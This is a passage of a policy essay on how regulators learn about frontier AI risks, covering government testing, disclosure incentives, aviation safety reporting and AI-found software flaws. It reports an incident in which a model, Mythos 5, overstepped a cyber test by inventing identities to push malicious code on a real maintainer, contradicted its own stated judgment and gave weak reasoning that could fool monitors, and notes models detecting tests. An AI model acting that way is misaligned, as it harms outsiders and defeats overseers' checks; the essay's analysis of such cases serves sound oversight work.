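Critics doubt that assessors who work in the company's offices will stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that such assessors would befriend staff and find it harder to criticise them. He also argued that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. These points conflict, because the conversations that make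 an assessment informative also build the friendships he worries about.

Money raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. When it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, it said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, and that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

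### Findings that led to fixes

In a few public cases, officials found a flaw that the developer had missed, and the developer fixed it. OpenAI described one in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). In July 2025 CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of misleading the AI could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

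This case shows nearly every step by which information can lead to safety. Officials learned something that the developer did not know, the developer changed its product, and the attack stopped working. CAISI needed no legal authority because OpenAI had an obvious interest in protecting its customers. OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry if the fix had been expensive or if the people at risk had not been its users. CAISI attacked the product after it had gone on sale, so the case is better evidence for continuing to test products after release than for delaying their release.

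Anthropic gave a comparable account in the same year. It let CAISI and AISI test prototype safeguards before deployment, and one method of evading them led it to restructure the safeguards instead of just blocking that method. Restructuring is more valuable, since a patch for one method may do little against the next. But Anthropic was describing its own work, and it did not publish how often attacks succeeded before and after.

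Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI had found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, citing the annual report of its parent department. This suggests that the companies' own tests had missed many vulnerabilities, but the count does not show how serious they were, how many the developers already knew about or how many they fixed.

Testers outside government have had similar results. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR (2026) reported that some had since been patched. In October METR described a three-week exercise at OpenAI, run with Redwood Research, that also found new weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. Skilled outsiders with good access seem to find problems fairly reliably, whether or not they work for a government.

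Officials had far more leverage over the two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department forced off the market in June 2026. Anthropic added a safety filter to return them to the market, but the public does not know how much danger the filter removed.

### Britain's test of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026

AISI tested one of those models, Mythos 5, in late July, about four weeks after the American controls ended. This is the most fully documented government test so far. AISI ran the model without its cyber filters, whereas the Commerce Department had tested whether a filter worked.

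AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves. The institute gave them a security challenge in a simulated computer network, typically to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total and let them use the internet, partly so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

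In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

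AISI learned of this only because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the case with similar accidents at AI companies and said the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running, but he considered the experiment good science and supported AISI's decision to disclose the incident.

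AISI's mistakes make the result harder to interpret. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable without going beyond the intended task. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought the instruction necessary. But the faulty prompts cannot fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos 5 did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

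AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely and promising an investigation, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The two organisations then worked together under terms that let a few researchers at each read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted copies. They published separate analyses on 23 October, and AISI began sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed the count of nine runs out of 43. It noted that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and had turned off safeguards that Anthropic's generally released models have.

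The main question was whether Mythos 5 had believed its targets were real. During the test it had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's analysis (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation. An agent on a long task keeps a summary of its progress, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer.

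With about four additions, the model said more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. This result depended somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between what the models said and did in three models.

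A regulator who had tested Mythos 5 by asking it questions would have been reassured. The dangerous behaviour appeared when the model had a hard task and many steps to pursue it, and tests of that kind take longer and are riskier for the tester. The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable guide. The model often justified the attack with poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues warned that an automated monitor might accept such reasoning and allow the behaviour.

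The clearest changes were at AISI, which paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring, and revised how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that most testing could resume. These changes make the testing safer, but they do not change the safety of Mythos 5.

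Newer Anthropic models behaved better, and Opus 5.5 produced no attacks in the replayed episode. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether this is because of better training or because newer models more often detect tests and behave accordingly. Järviniemi and colleagues thought this detection might explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it detected simulations too often for them to trust the results.

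The dates do not show whether the British findings influenced Opus 5.5. METR published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of the model on 22 September, seven weeks after AISI disclosed the incident and a month before the joint work appeared. Anthropic therefore had some time to respond to the findings, but it may equally have made the improvement for other reasons.

### How far the evidence reaches

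Published cases show that government testers can find flaws that developers have missed, and that developers sometimes fix them quickly, but they don't show how often this happens. Most accounts of successful fixes come from the companies, which have much more reason to publicise a flaw they repaired in a day than one they left alone. Government secrecy further reduces the number of published cases.

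There is also no comparison group to show what would have happened to the same model without the government test. OpenAI might have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws itself a week later, or an attacker might have found them first. Developers could make the comparison easier by giving officials a sealed list of known weaknesses before testing starts. Anything the testers found that was not on the list would then be new to the developer.

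Models are changing faster than the tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, a November post for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that the abilities models need for AI research were also becoming more difficult to measure. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) found that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

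Models also answer differently depending on who is asking. Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the user's identity, and found that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. If models treat government testers the same way, they will look somewhat better in official tests than they do in public use.

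Expert staff are also scarce. Chiodo argued that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit work that none of its members understands. AISI has recruited strong technical staff while paying less than private companies, but a state emergency office that receives a dense incident report may have nobody who can judge it. Outside bodies also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

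The evidence is therefore good enough to justify continued testing by people with deep access, including after a model's release, but too thin to estimate how many accidents or attacks such testing prevents. There is also little evidence that officials need a licensing power to get flaws fixed, since the best-documented repairs were voluntary. However, those repairs were mostly cheap and in the developer's own interest, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if officials found a danger that it could remove only by delaying or withdrawing a profitable model.

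## Why a developer would tell its regulator the truth

A developer has a reason to keep quiet about a danger if it can remove the danger only by delaying a profitable model. Economists have studied similar choices since the early 1980s, mostly those of sellers who know more than their customers. In some of their models, the seller reveals everything, including bad news, even though no law requires it.

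### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Customers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may be vague but cannot lie, because customers can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to a guarantee. If the label says "at least six", customers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the box has no label, they should assume it is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

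Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and suggested that it could apply to a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator. In his proof, no firm will send a report that makes it look worse than full disclosure would. But if the regulator's beliefs are right on average, some firms can look better than they are only if others look worse than they are. So no firm can look better than it is, and the reports reveal everything that matters to the decision.

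Suppose officials ask a developer for its test results on hacking, chemistry and biology, and it sends only the first two. By this reasoning, the officials should assume the biology result is terrible. A developer with a mediocre result would therefore send it, so that officials don't assume it is worse.

This works only if officials know that the developer has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered managers who might have nothing to disclose. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have run a biology test, and 10 of those 50 found a danger. The 40 with good results publish them, and the other 60 developers stay silent. The 10 that found a danger can hide it by staying silent, because the other 50 silent developers never ran the test. Officials who assumed that every silent developer had found a danger would be wrong about five out of six of them.

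Officials must also be able to check what a developer tells them. Grossman contrasted the number of oranges in a box, which can be counted, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. A developer's statement that its model is safe is also too vague. Officials with access to the model can check a claim that it refused 97% of a given list of requests, but they would still not know about other lists on which it did badly. Milgrom acknowledged that his result assumes the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

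A regulator with few staff has a further problem, because it may be unable to review everything a developer could show it. Milgrom also analysed a buyer with this limit, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable items. The buyer should then assume that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. People are often less suspicious than that. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the receivers were not sceptical enough when nothing was disclosed, unless they got repeated feedback. AI regulators get little of that feedback, because they review few models and may never learn what a company left out.

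A law can require disclosure, as California's does for serious incidents, but the requirement may discourage companies from looking for problems. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that firms investigate risks more when they are allowed to withhold bad results. The public can be better off under a voluntary rule if the extra knowledge is worth more than the lost disclosures. A regulator can avoid part of this problem by requiring companies to run tests as well as report the results, but only for dangers it has already thought of.

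Polinsky and Shavell found that if a firm is liable for all the harm its product causes, even if it was not careless, it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. This result is less useful for catastrophic risks, because a developer cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer finds a danger in a new model shortly before launch. If it reports the danger, the regulator will delay the launch, which will cost the developer $5 million. If it conceals the danger, there is a 20% chance that the regulator will find out and fine it $20 million. The expected cost of concealment is therefore 0.2 × $20 million, or $4 million. That is less than $5 million, so a developer that cares only about money will conceal the danger.

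Officials can change the decision by raising the probability of discovery above 0.25, the break-even point with the original delay and fine. At 0.3, concealment has an expected cost of $6 million, so reporting is cheaper. Officials can also leave the probability alone and promise leniency, such as a quicker review for companies that come forward. If that cuts the cost of reporting to $3 million, the company again reports, because concealment has an expected cost of $4 million.

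The size of the fine matters just as much. A penalty of $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation, would not deter the company in this example, because it would save money by concealing even if it were certain to be caught. Real companies also risk losing customers and the goodwill of federal officials, and some care about safety for its own sake. The company in the example may not be typical, but it is the kind a regulator should worry about.

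### The ratchet effect

The example covers a single launch, but developers deal with the same officials repeatedly. A firm that reveals more may face stricter rules later, and a firm that expects this will reveal less from the start. Economists call this the ratchet effect, a term from studies of Soviet planning, where a factory that beat its production target could expect a higher target the next year. An AI developer that reports a worrying ability in one model might face extra tests on its next one, while a rival that looked less carefully would not.

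Suppose the developer expects a report to bring extra scrutiny of its next model, at a cost of $2 million. The table adds that amount to the cost of reporting.

| Situation | Cost of reporting ($ million) | Expected cost of concealing ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 4 | Conceal |
| Discovery more likely | 5 | 6 | Report |
| Leniency | 3 | 4 | Report |
| Discovery more likely, with ratchet | 7 | 6 | Conceal |
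| Leniency, with ratchet | 5 | 4 | Conceal |
| Both remedies, with ratchet | 5 | 6 | Report |

Either remedy was enough on its own without the ratchet, but the regulator needs both once the ratchet is included. The ratchet would matter less if officials treated companies they caught concealing information even more harshly on later models than companies that disclosed it.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Wills argues that companies will cooperate if they know that openness can earn them lighter oversight. This depends on officials keeping that implicit promise, which is hard when a company has just told them something alarming. In June 2026, OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do, and the White House then asked it to limit the launch. That would not reassure other developers, although officials might have made the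 same request if OpenAI had told them less.

A regulator can weaken the ratchet by applying any new test to every comparable developer. The company that reported the danger still pays for the test, but its honesty does not put it behind its rivals.

### Fifty years of aviation reports

American aviation has tried leniency on a large scale. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

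The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview by the pilots' association AOPA with Linda Connell, who ran NASA's later system until 2018. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that another body should receive the information, and suggested NASA. NASA already had researchers studying human error, and it could not fine pilots or suspend their licences. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role would deter people from reporting, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, so it agreed to pay for the system and let NASA run it.

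The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Anyone can send a report, and most come from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers. At least two analysts read each report within five working days, and they may call the sender for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the sender and destroys the original. It also returns a dated slip that the sender can use as proof of reporting.

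The slip proving that a pilot reported an event to NASA is valuable because it can protect the pilot from punishment. Under the FAA policy quoted in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence if they reported the event within 10 days, though it may still find that they broke a rule. The protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the pilot had no violation in an FAA enforcement case in the previous five years. These conditions address the danger that people will take more risks if they can escape punishment by confessing.

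NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally gets more than 10,000, with a total above 2.3 million. The FAA had received few if any, which suggests that who receives the reports matters a great deal, although officials were also working to strengthen the promise of immunity, and that may explain part of the difference. Immunity cannot be the only motive, because Connell said that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with broken rules.

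NASA has no authority to fix the problems reported to it, but it has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could. For example, pilots reported that mirrors at a solar plant in the California desert were shining blinding light into cockpits, and the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors. Reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. NASA admits that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. It does not verify the reports, so they are better evidence that a hazard exists than of how common it is.

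Information can also reach a regulator and go unused. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found 15,214 earlier cases of helicopters and commercial aircraft coming close to each other near the airport in just over three years. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told FlightGlobal and other media that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "could have used any time". NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concluded that the FAA had neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in time. Homendy's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), added that the FAA could not document the annual reviews of helicopter routes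 that its own rules required.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A pilot who reports a mistake risks a suspended licence, and NASA can remove that risk by leaving out the pilot's name. Anonymity would give less protection to an AI developer, which risks a delayed product and the loss of trade secrets. There are only a few frontier developers, so anyone who follows the industry could identify an unnamed company from a report that its latest model attacked a software project.

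Aviation reports about hazards such as a confusing taxiway help other pilots and are mostly safe to publish, but a developer's description of how to get past a model's safeguards could help attackers. The FAA's immunity also excludes deliberate violations. A developer that hides a danger to avoid a delay has acted deliberately, so the same terms would protect it only for mistakes it had not noticed at the time.

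The United States also has no obvious equivalent of NASA for AI. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic. Developers might reasonably suspect that what they tell CAISI's testers will reach the officials who can shut them down.

Aviation's system for reporting near misses suits individual engineers better than companies. An engineer who reports that a colleague skipped a safety test is like a pilot who reports a near miss, and a large developer has enough engineers that the one who reports can remain anonymous.

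### Employees as a check on company reports

Legal protection for whistleblowers makes it harder for a company to hide what it knows. Suppose ten employees know about a concealed danger, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling officials. The chance that at least one tells them is about 18%. If legal protection raises each employee's chance to 3%, the chance that at least one tells them rises to about 26%, just above the break-even point in the worked example. In reality, employees influence each other, so if nobody is used to speaking up, the danger may stay hidden however many people know about it.

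Fear of retaliation can keep staff from reporting problems, even inside a safety agency. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* describes testimony that air traffic staff feared reprisals and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". SB 53 protects some safety staff at frontier developers from retaliation if they report a serious danger. It doesn't remove the financial deterrent for the many AI employees who own shares in their company and would lose money if a launch failed.

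### Supervision as an alternative to reports

Under supervision, a regulator could rely less on what people choose to send it, because officials have standing powers to inspect a company and question its staff. They also have discretion over how to respond to what they learn. Wills traces the method to banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and examine new products before they go on sale. For AI, he proposes that legislators forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision, which would make supervision a form of licensing. Officials might begin with informal advice and later delay a release or revoke a licence if they found a serious risk.

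Supervision meets two of the conditions in the disclosure models. Officials who can read a developer's internal records can see whether it ran a biology test, so a developer with a bad result cannot pretend it never ran one. The officials can also check whether a report left something out. METR's staff at Anthropic have some of this access but no power to order changes.

Bennett's *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that periodic inspections and standard reports are inadequate for an industry that moves this fast. He wants officials to follow individual companies continuously and get to know each one well. They would not necessarily need desks in the companies' offices, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have them at power plants.

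Discretion also makes supervision risky. Wills warns that officials may act arbitrarily or become too deferential to the companies they oversee, and that the secrets they hold may attract hackers. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, and he believes frontier AI meets that test.

Supervisors would still depend on developers to be candid. A few officials cannot read everything that thousands of employees write, and employees who know that officials are reading may write less down. The shortage of expert staff would also limit supervisors. Even the FAA relies on manufacturers' employees for part of its aircraft certification work.

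### What secrecy costs

Developers will tell officials more if they trust them to keep it secret, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials acted on the information. NASA eases this problem by publishing edited versions of many reports while hiding who sent them. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* lets anyone search these versions, so researchers and journalists can look for hazards that the FAA has neglected. However, once NASA has destroyed the original reports, nobody can go back and check them.

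An AI regulator could not easily copy this arrangement, since the contents of a report may be as sensitive as the sender's name. The American framework of August 2026 was at the other extreme, with even the rules kept private. Developers may speak more freely as a result, but the public cannot tell whether officials found nothing in a review or ignored a warning.

Officials could publish more about their own conduct without exposing what companies tell them. They could state how many reports they received, how many led to a change and how long they took to respond. They could also release technical details of a flaw once attackers can no longer exploit it. An independent body with security clearance could read the full files and judge whether the response was adequate. The NTSB did something similar for aviation when it examined the near misses around Reagan National, but only after the collision.

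## Who is told first about software vulnerabilities that AI finds

Long before AI models could find software flaws, security researchers developed a routine for handling them, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then keeps quiet for an agreed time while the maker confirms the problem and prepares a fix. The maker then releases the fix, and the public learns what was wrong. If several companies' products contain the same faulty code, a coordinator can contact them all. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, runs a programme for the same purpose and describes it in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

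The difficulty is deciding whom else to tell before the fix is ready. Suppose each organisation that hears about a flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 11% with 12 organisations, 39% with 50, and 87% with 200. The benefit of telling one more organisation usually falls as the list grows. The software's maker can protect every user by writing a fix, while the fiftieth company on the list can probably protect only itself and its customers. This is a good reason to tell makers first, but doing so leaves organisations such as hospitals and small banks exposed for longer.

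Coordinators may not know who needs the warning. Many commercial programs contain open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse, but few of their sellers list it. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, open-source software that records what a program does. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected products.

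### Glasswing and Daybreak

Coordinated disclosure works best when flaws are reported slowly enough for software makers to deal with them one by one. Anthropic's Mythos Preview made this much harder in April 2026. Anthropic said the model had found serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected that other models would soon match it and that less careful people might use them, so it gave the model to selected defenders first, through Project Glasswing.

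Anthropic's named launch partners were Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was extending the scheme to about 150 more organisations, which would bring the total to around 200. De Mooy put the total for early August at only about 100, possibly because some invited organisations did not yet have access.

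The figure of 10,000 refers to flaws that partners found, and a software maker that receives hundreds of reports in a week has to leave some waiting. A partner that scans its own code can fix what it finds without telling anyone. But if it scans an open-source library that its competitors also use, it learns about their weaknesses too. Anthropic limited the partners to defensive work and promised to share what it learned with the wider industry, but companies outside the scheme still had to wait for that information.

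OpenAI objected to this kind of hand-picked list. CyberScoop quoted the company as saying it did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI said it would rather admit as many legitimate defenders as it could verify. It says its Daybreak programme takes applications from businesses and security professionals, who may use the models only for authorised defensive work.

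Daybreak still has levels of access. In August OpenAI added partners including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare, Engadget reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Some members also got GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model less likely to refuse risky security tasks. OpenAI also started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source volunteers turn vulnerability reports into fixes. More than 30 projects had joined when ITPro reported on it, including the programming languages Python and Go and the file-transfer tool cURL.

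Anthropic and OpenAI designed these schemes themselves, although by July both reportedly needed government approval for their partner lists.

### How GOLD EAGLE handles a report

On 14 July 2026, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the June order required. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department. Software companies, open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

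GOLD EAGLE collects reports of flaws that AI models have found. Officials also planned to search for more with closed models from frontier developers, and a senior White House official told reporters that these included Mythos. The staff look for duplicates, since companies that scan the same library will often report the same flaw. They also coordinate checks that the flaws are real and decide which are most urgent. K&L Gates said that GOLD EAGLE sends selected reports to VINCE, an online system where the CERT Coordination Center, the finder and the software's maker can work on a fix together.

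VINCE dates from 2020, although some coverage of the launch presented it as new. Finders can use it anonymously, but CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that anonymity limits their part in the discussion. CISA has since been moving its own cases to a successor, VINCE-NT, and would take reports only through VINCE-NT after 17 November, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*.

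The CERT Coordination Center and CISA already use a shared method that sorts flaws by urgency without giving each a numerical score. By late July, officials had not said how the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse would set its own priorities, how companies could join, or how officials would protect the information companies send. The clearinghouse is supposed to give repair instructions to government agencies and private organisations, Consumer Finance Monitor reported, but the launch announcement did not specify who would get them first.

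The White House said at the launch that GOLD EAGLE had begun collecting and prioritising vulnerabilities and coordinating scans. To judge whether the exchange makes software safer, outsiders would also need to know what share of the reported flaws software makers had fixed, how long the fixes took and how often attackers exploited flaws before they were fixed.

The legal protection for companies that submit reports was also uncertain. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information can shield companies that meet its conditions from lawsuits, public-records requests and antitrust claims. The law had lapsed and returned several times, and at the launch it was due to expire on 30 September. K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that sending a report through a university platform would count as sharing it with the government. Researchers who find flaws depend on a Justice Department policy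 against prosecuting those who act in good faith. That policy does not stop private lawsuits, and any administration can change it.

In aviation, NASA receives reports that pilots would not send to the agency that can punish them. The institute at Carnegie Mellon that runs VINCE could play a similar role for software. As a federally funded research centre, it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. But it must also fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department. A company worried about what the military might do with an unfixed flaw would find this arrangement less reassuring than NASA's promise to pilots. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* also concluded that success depends on whether companies trust the system enough to share what they find.

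### Small banks, hospitals and open-source projects

The rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that the June order mentions buy most of their software, so they usually have to wait for a supplier's fix and then find someone to install it. If a machine cannot be patched, as happens with custom industrial equipment, they need advice on other ways to reduce the risk. Cybersecurity Dive reported that GOLD EAGLE could give such advice.

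Faster warnings do little to help an organisation that cannot act on them. *Gold Eagle*, a critique by the security consultancy Luta Security, argues that the government and most private organisations still lack the basic internal processes for handling vulnerability reports. If that is right, a clearinghouse that doubles the number of reports may mainly add to the backlog.

Volunteers on open-source projects have to write the fixes that everyone else installs. Experts in the clearinghouse could help them understand a vulnerability report and repair the code. Users sometimes write their own fixes for old versions that a project no longer supports, and the clearinghouse could tell other users about those fixes. The White House promised open-source maintainers its "full support" but did not tell reporters how much money or staff time that meant.

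Consumer Finance Monitor expected that bank supervisors would eventually treat participation in GOLD EAGLE, or at least consideration of its warnings, as part of sound risk management. A community bank would then have to handle a stream of technical reports with a small staff, while JPMorganChase has had Mythos since April.

### If news of a flaw leaks early

A leak does the most harm when the faulty software is widely used. Suppose researchers use an AI model to find a critical flaw in a programming language that most websites run on. They tell the volunteers who maintain the language, and the volunteers need a week to write and test a fix. On the fifth day, someone accidentally reveals the flaw. Attackers can immediately start trying to exploit it, while website owners still have no fix to install. The volunteers must either release a fix they haven't finished testing or leave those websites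 exposed for two more days.

Without knowing how easy the flaw was to exploit, website owners would also have to choose between keeping their sites open at the risk of an attack and restricting their services until the fix arrived. The leak would harm those that restricted their services even if no attack came.

Website owners would benefit from a longer list of early recipients only if they were on it, and a warning sent to the owners of most of the world's websites would in effect be public. For software used that widely, officials and researchers can either warn a few large operators early or keep the list very short and prepare everyone to install the fix on the day it comes out. AI makes the second option more attractive because attackers can now turn news of a flaw into a working attack within minutes.

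### Weaknesses in encryption

A software maker can repair an ordinary bug in its own product. But the encryption that protects bank logins and private messages depends on published mathematical methods that thousands of products share. If one of these methods turns out to be weak, the owners of all the products that use it have to replace it, which can take years.

Anthropic published some of its findings on encryption openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use, so nobody needed time to prepare. On 30 November Anthropic published work on lattices, the mathematics behind some "post-quantum" methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The proposed attack would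 need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten today's systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI kept a separate group of findings secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI since the summer that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

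On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but did not say which cryptographic methods were weak. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that, on the same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum methods.

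That evening Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, wrote on social media: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He told followers to assume that the weaknesses affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common methods on the web. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves, and its price fell as much as 14%, from about $59,300 to about $50,900, according to *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026).

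Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December to try to calm the speculation. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but they did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates. They also rescheduled the replacement of their own systems' encryption, which had been several years away, for the first half of 2027.

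The agencies' advice gave outsiders clues about what the agencies were withholding. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted people to abandon that the secret might be an attack by ordinary computers on common 256-bit elliptic curves. Officials could not easily have avoided giving such clues, since people need to know what to replace. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects this and other clues and argues that the government handled the news badly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, had published one short statement that named no methods. Soghoian wanted officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and wanted NIST to speak for the government. He feared that frightened companies would rush their upgrades and accidentally take down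 important systems.

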